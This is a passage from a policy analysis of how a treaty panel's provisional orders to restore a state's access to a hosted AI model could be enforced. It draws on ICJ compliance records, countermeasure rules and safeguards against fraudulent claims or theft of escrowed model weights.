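No court officer can force a state to reconnect a service. In theory, the United Nations Security Council can enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice, but Ramsden and Jiang (2022) write in *The Dialogic Function of ICJ Provisional Measures Decisions* that the UN Charter's wording arguably does not cover provisional measures. Sebutinde, a judge at the Court, writes that in practice the Council steps in only if the breach is extremely serious.

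The Council came close to enforcing an order after Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The Court ordered Iran to release the hostages, and on 31 December the Council deplored Iran's failure to do so and threatened further measures. Two weeks later, the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions. The United States and China, the most likely hosts for a leading AI service, can each veto enforcement of an order against itself.

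National courts are not much help either. The winner of an arbitration can ask them to seize the loser's assets, but states have immunity for most property used for public purposes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity in cases about Nazi war crimes. When a court in Rome later allowed claimants to pursue German cultural institutes, Germany brought a second case. Awards to foreign investors have unusually strong enforcement rules, yet *Compliance Politics and International Investment Disputes* found that nobody had systematically studied whether states comply with them.

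A state that ignores a provisional order commits a separate wrong. In 2017 the Court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 it found that Ukraine had not proved that the ban on the Mejlis was racial discrimination, but that Russia had still violated the order by keeping the ban in place. Similarly, the Singapore courts eventually decided that a party must obey a dispute board even if the board was wrong. The remedy for breaching a provisional order is weak, though. Saengkrai and Yüksel note that the Court has usually only declared that a breach occurred.

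The recipient could also respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are permitted in answer to another state's breach. *Countermeasures*, the commentary on the international rules, calls them a feature of a decentralised system in which injured states try to vindicate their own rights. For example, the recipient might suspend a tariff concession it had promised the host, but the response has to be proportionate.

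Under Article 52 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an injured state must call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures. It can take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without the notice and the offer. It must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, unless the other state is not taking part in that procedure in good faith.

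These rules give a host some reason to obey. If the host restores the service and goes to arbitration, the recipient has to lift its countermeasures, but if the host ignores the order, the recipient can keep them in place. The treaty should state whether the panel counts as a tribunal for this purpose.

Countermeasures favour strong states, however, and a small country that restricted trade with the United States might hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. A recipient might also stop observing limits on its own AI work that it had accepted in return for access, which could endanger everybody. The treaty could prevent this by listing the benefits that each side may suspend. A host could also call the cutoff a countermeasure against an earlier breach by the recipient, but it would then have to meet the same conditions.

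The host might worry more about its other customers. If it has sold guarantees to 20 governments, all of them will notice when it defies a panel. Some will look for another supplier or demand a larger deposit. This pressure is weaker if only one or two countries can offer a comparable model.

### How often states obey provisional orders

States have obeyed the International Court of Justice's provisional measures about half the time since the LaGrand ruling of 2001, and the rate is falling. This estimate comes from Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, which cites a 2023 study by Matei Alexianu. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) also gives a figure of around 50 per cent.

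The estimate rests on few cases, most of them unusually bitter. Ramsden and Jiang found that the Court had ordered provisional measures in 23 cases in its history. Ten were mainly about international peace and security, ten were about human rights, and only three were about neither. A state fighting a war has much stronger reasons to disobey than one arguing about a software service. Researchers also have to decide whether partial compliance counts as obedience. *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024) provides data on orders from 1947 to 2023 that others could use to check the figure.

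An order to restore AI access would closely resemble the Court's February 2023 order that Azerbaijan end a blockade of 120,000 ethnic Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh. Nothing had changed 43 days later, according to *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian, 2023).

States seem to obey final rulings more often than provisional orders. Webb reviews about a decade of the Court's judgments. Of the 13 she classes by compliance, states obeyed five fully, four partly and four not at all. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states appear to have complied in 14 of 15 cases. Webb suggests that this rate may be higher because the disputes are often technical and concern a single issue, such as the release of a detained ship. That is encouraging for a panel with a narrow technical task, although a ship usually matters less to a government than a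 leading AI model.

States have also obeyed some orders to pay. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica the $378,890.59 that the Court awarded for environmental damage, and Uganda reportedly paid the first $65 million of the $325 million it owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Both were final awards, so they are only indirect evidence about whether states would obey provisional orders.

The same state can obey one tribunal and defy another. India rejects the recent rulings on the Indus Waters Treaty, but in 2021 its Supreme Court ended criminal proceedings against Italian marines, as an arbitral tribunal had required. Russia refused to appear in a case about the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and lost, but it settled with the Netherlands two years after the tribunal awarded damages.

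States are much better at reporting on their compliance than at complying. According to Völkerrechtsblog, they have always submitted reports when the Court ordered them to. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) notes that the Court has ordered parties to report on their compliance since at least 1998. In January 2026 the Court published 12 reports from Myanmar, almost 1,600 pages in all, and since February its rules have made publication the normal practice. A panel should require the host to report every day how many requests the service completed, since a host that refuses to restore the service might still send the figures.

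The order also has to be precise. After the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters, Colombian representatives pointed out that the Court had never told their navy to leave. To avoid the same response, an order on AI access should read "complete at least 9 million requests a day from noon on 10 March" rather than "restore reasonable access".

Alexianu (2024) argues in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* that orders matter even when a state does not obey them at once. An order could, for instance, give other governments a reason to put pressure on the host, but the recipient's hospitals would still be waiting for access.

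### The case against provisional orders

The most serious objection is that host states will not consent. Beamguard points out that a state that accepts a court's final judgment expects a full hearing first, but provisional measures follow a limited review and a very short hearing. A host has even more reason to object if the order overrides its own view of a security threat.

A treaty could meet part of this objection by letting the host keep the service off if it pays into the fund for every day it does so. A rich host could easily afford $1.1 million a day, but the recipient would at least have money for a replacement, which may be the most that a small country could get from a superpower.

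Escrowed weights would be much harder to agree on. According to UN Today, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. A company this careful about who uses a model is unlikely to leave the weights with a foreign custodian.

A dishonest recipient might also invent a cutoff to obtain the weights. It could block its own agencies' requests and blame the host, or provoke a suspension by letting attackers use its accounts. A third country that wanted the model could sabotage the connection. Test requests from several countries would expose the crudest of these tricks. A claimant could also be required to post a deposit, which it would lose if the panel found the claim fraudulent. The best protection is to give the panel no way to release the weights, because a false claim would then gain the recipient only a service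 it already had.

Spies would have good reason to target the panel. Its three members would see unpatched flaws and perhaps attack code, and bribing or blackmailing two of them could decide a case. The members should examine such material only on the host's premises and never hold the model weights. An outside body could appoint the chair.

These precautions would not protect the custodian, which would be a target even if no dispute ever arose. If thieves had a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year, the chance over ten years would be almost 10 per cent. Splitting an encrypted copy among several custodians would reduce the risk but would also slow any emergency use of the model.

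Finally, the panel might be wrong, and its order might give a dangerous capability to people who misuse it. With hosted access, the panel can limit the damage by restoring service only to named agencies, while the company keeps the new filters on and continues to watch for attacks. The host could also keep a right to close access for 72 hours if new evidence appeared, while the panel decided whether to extend the closure. The treaty would have to limit how often a host could do this, because a few closures in a row would amount to another cutoff.
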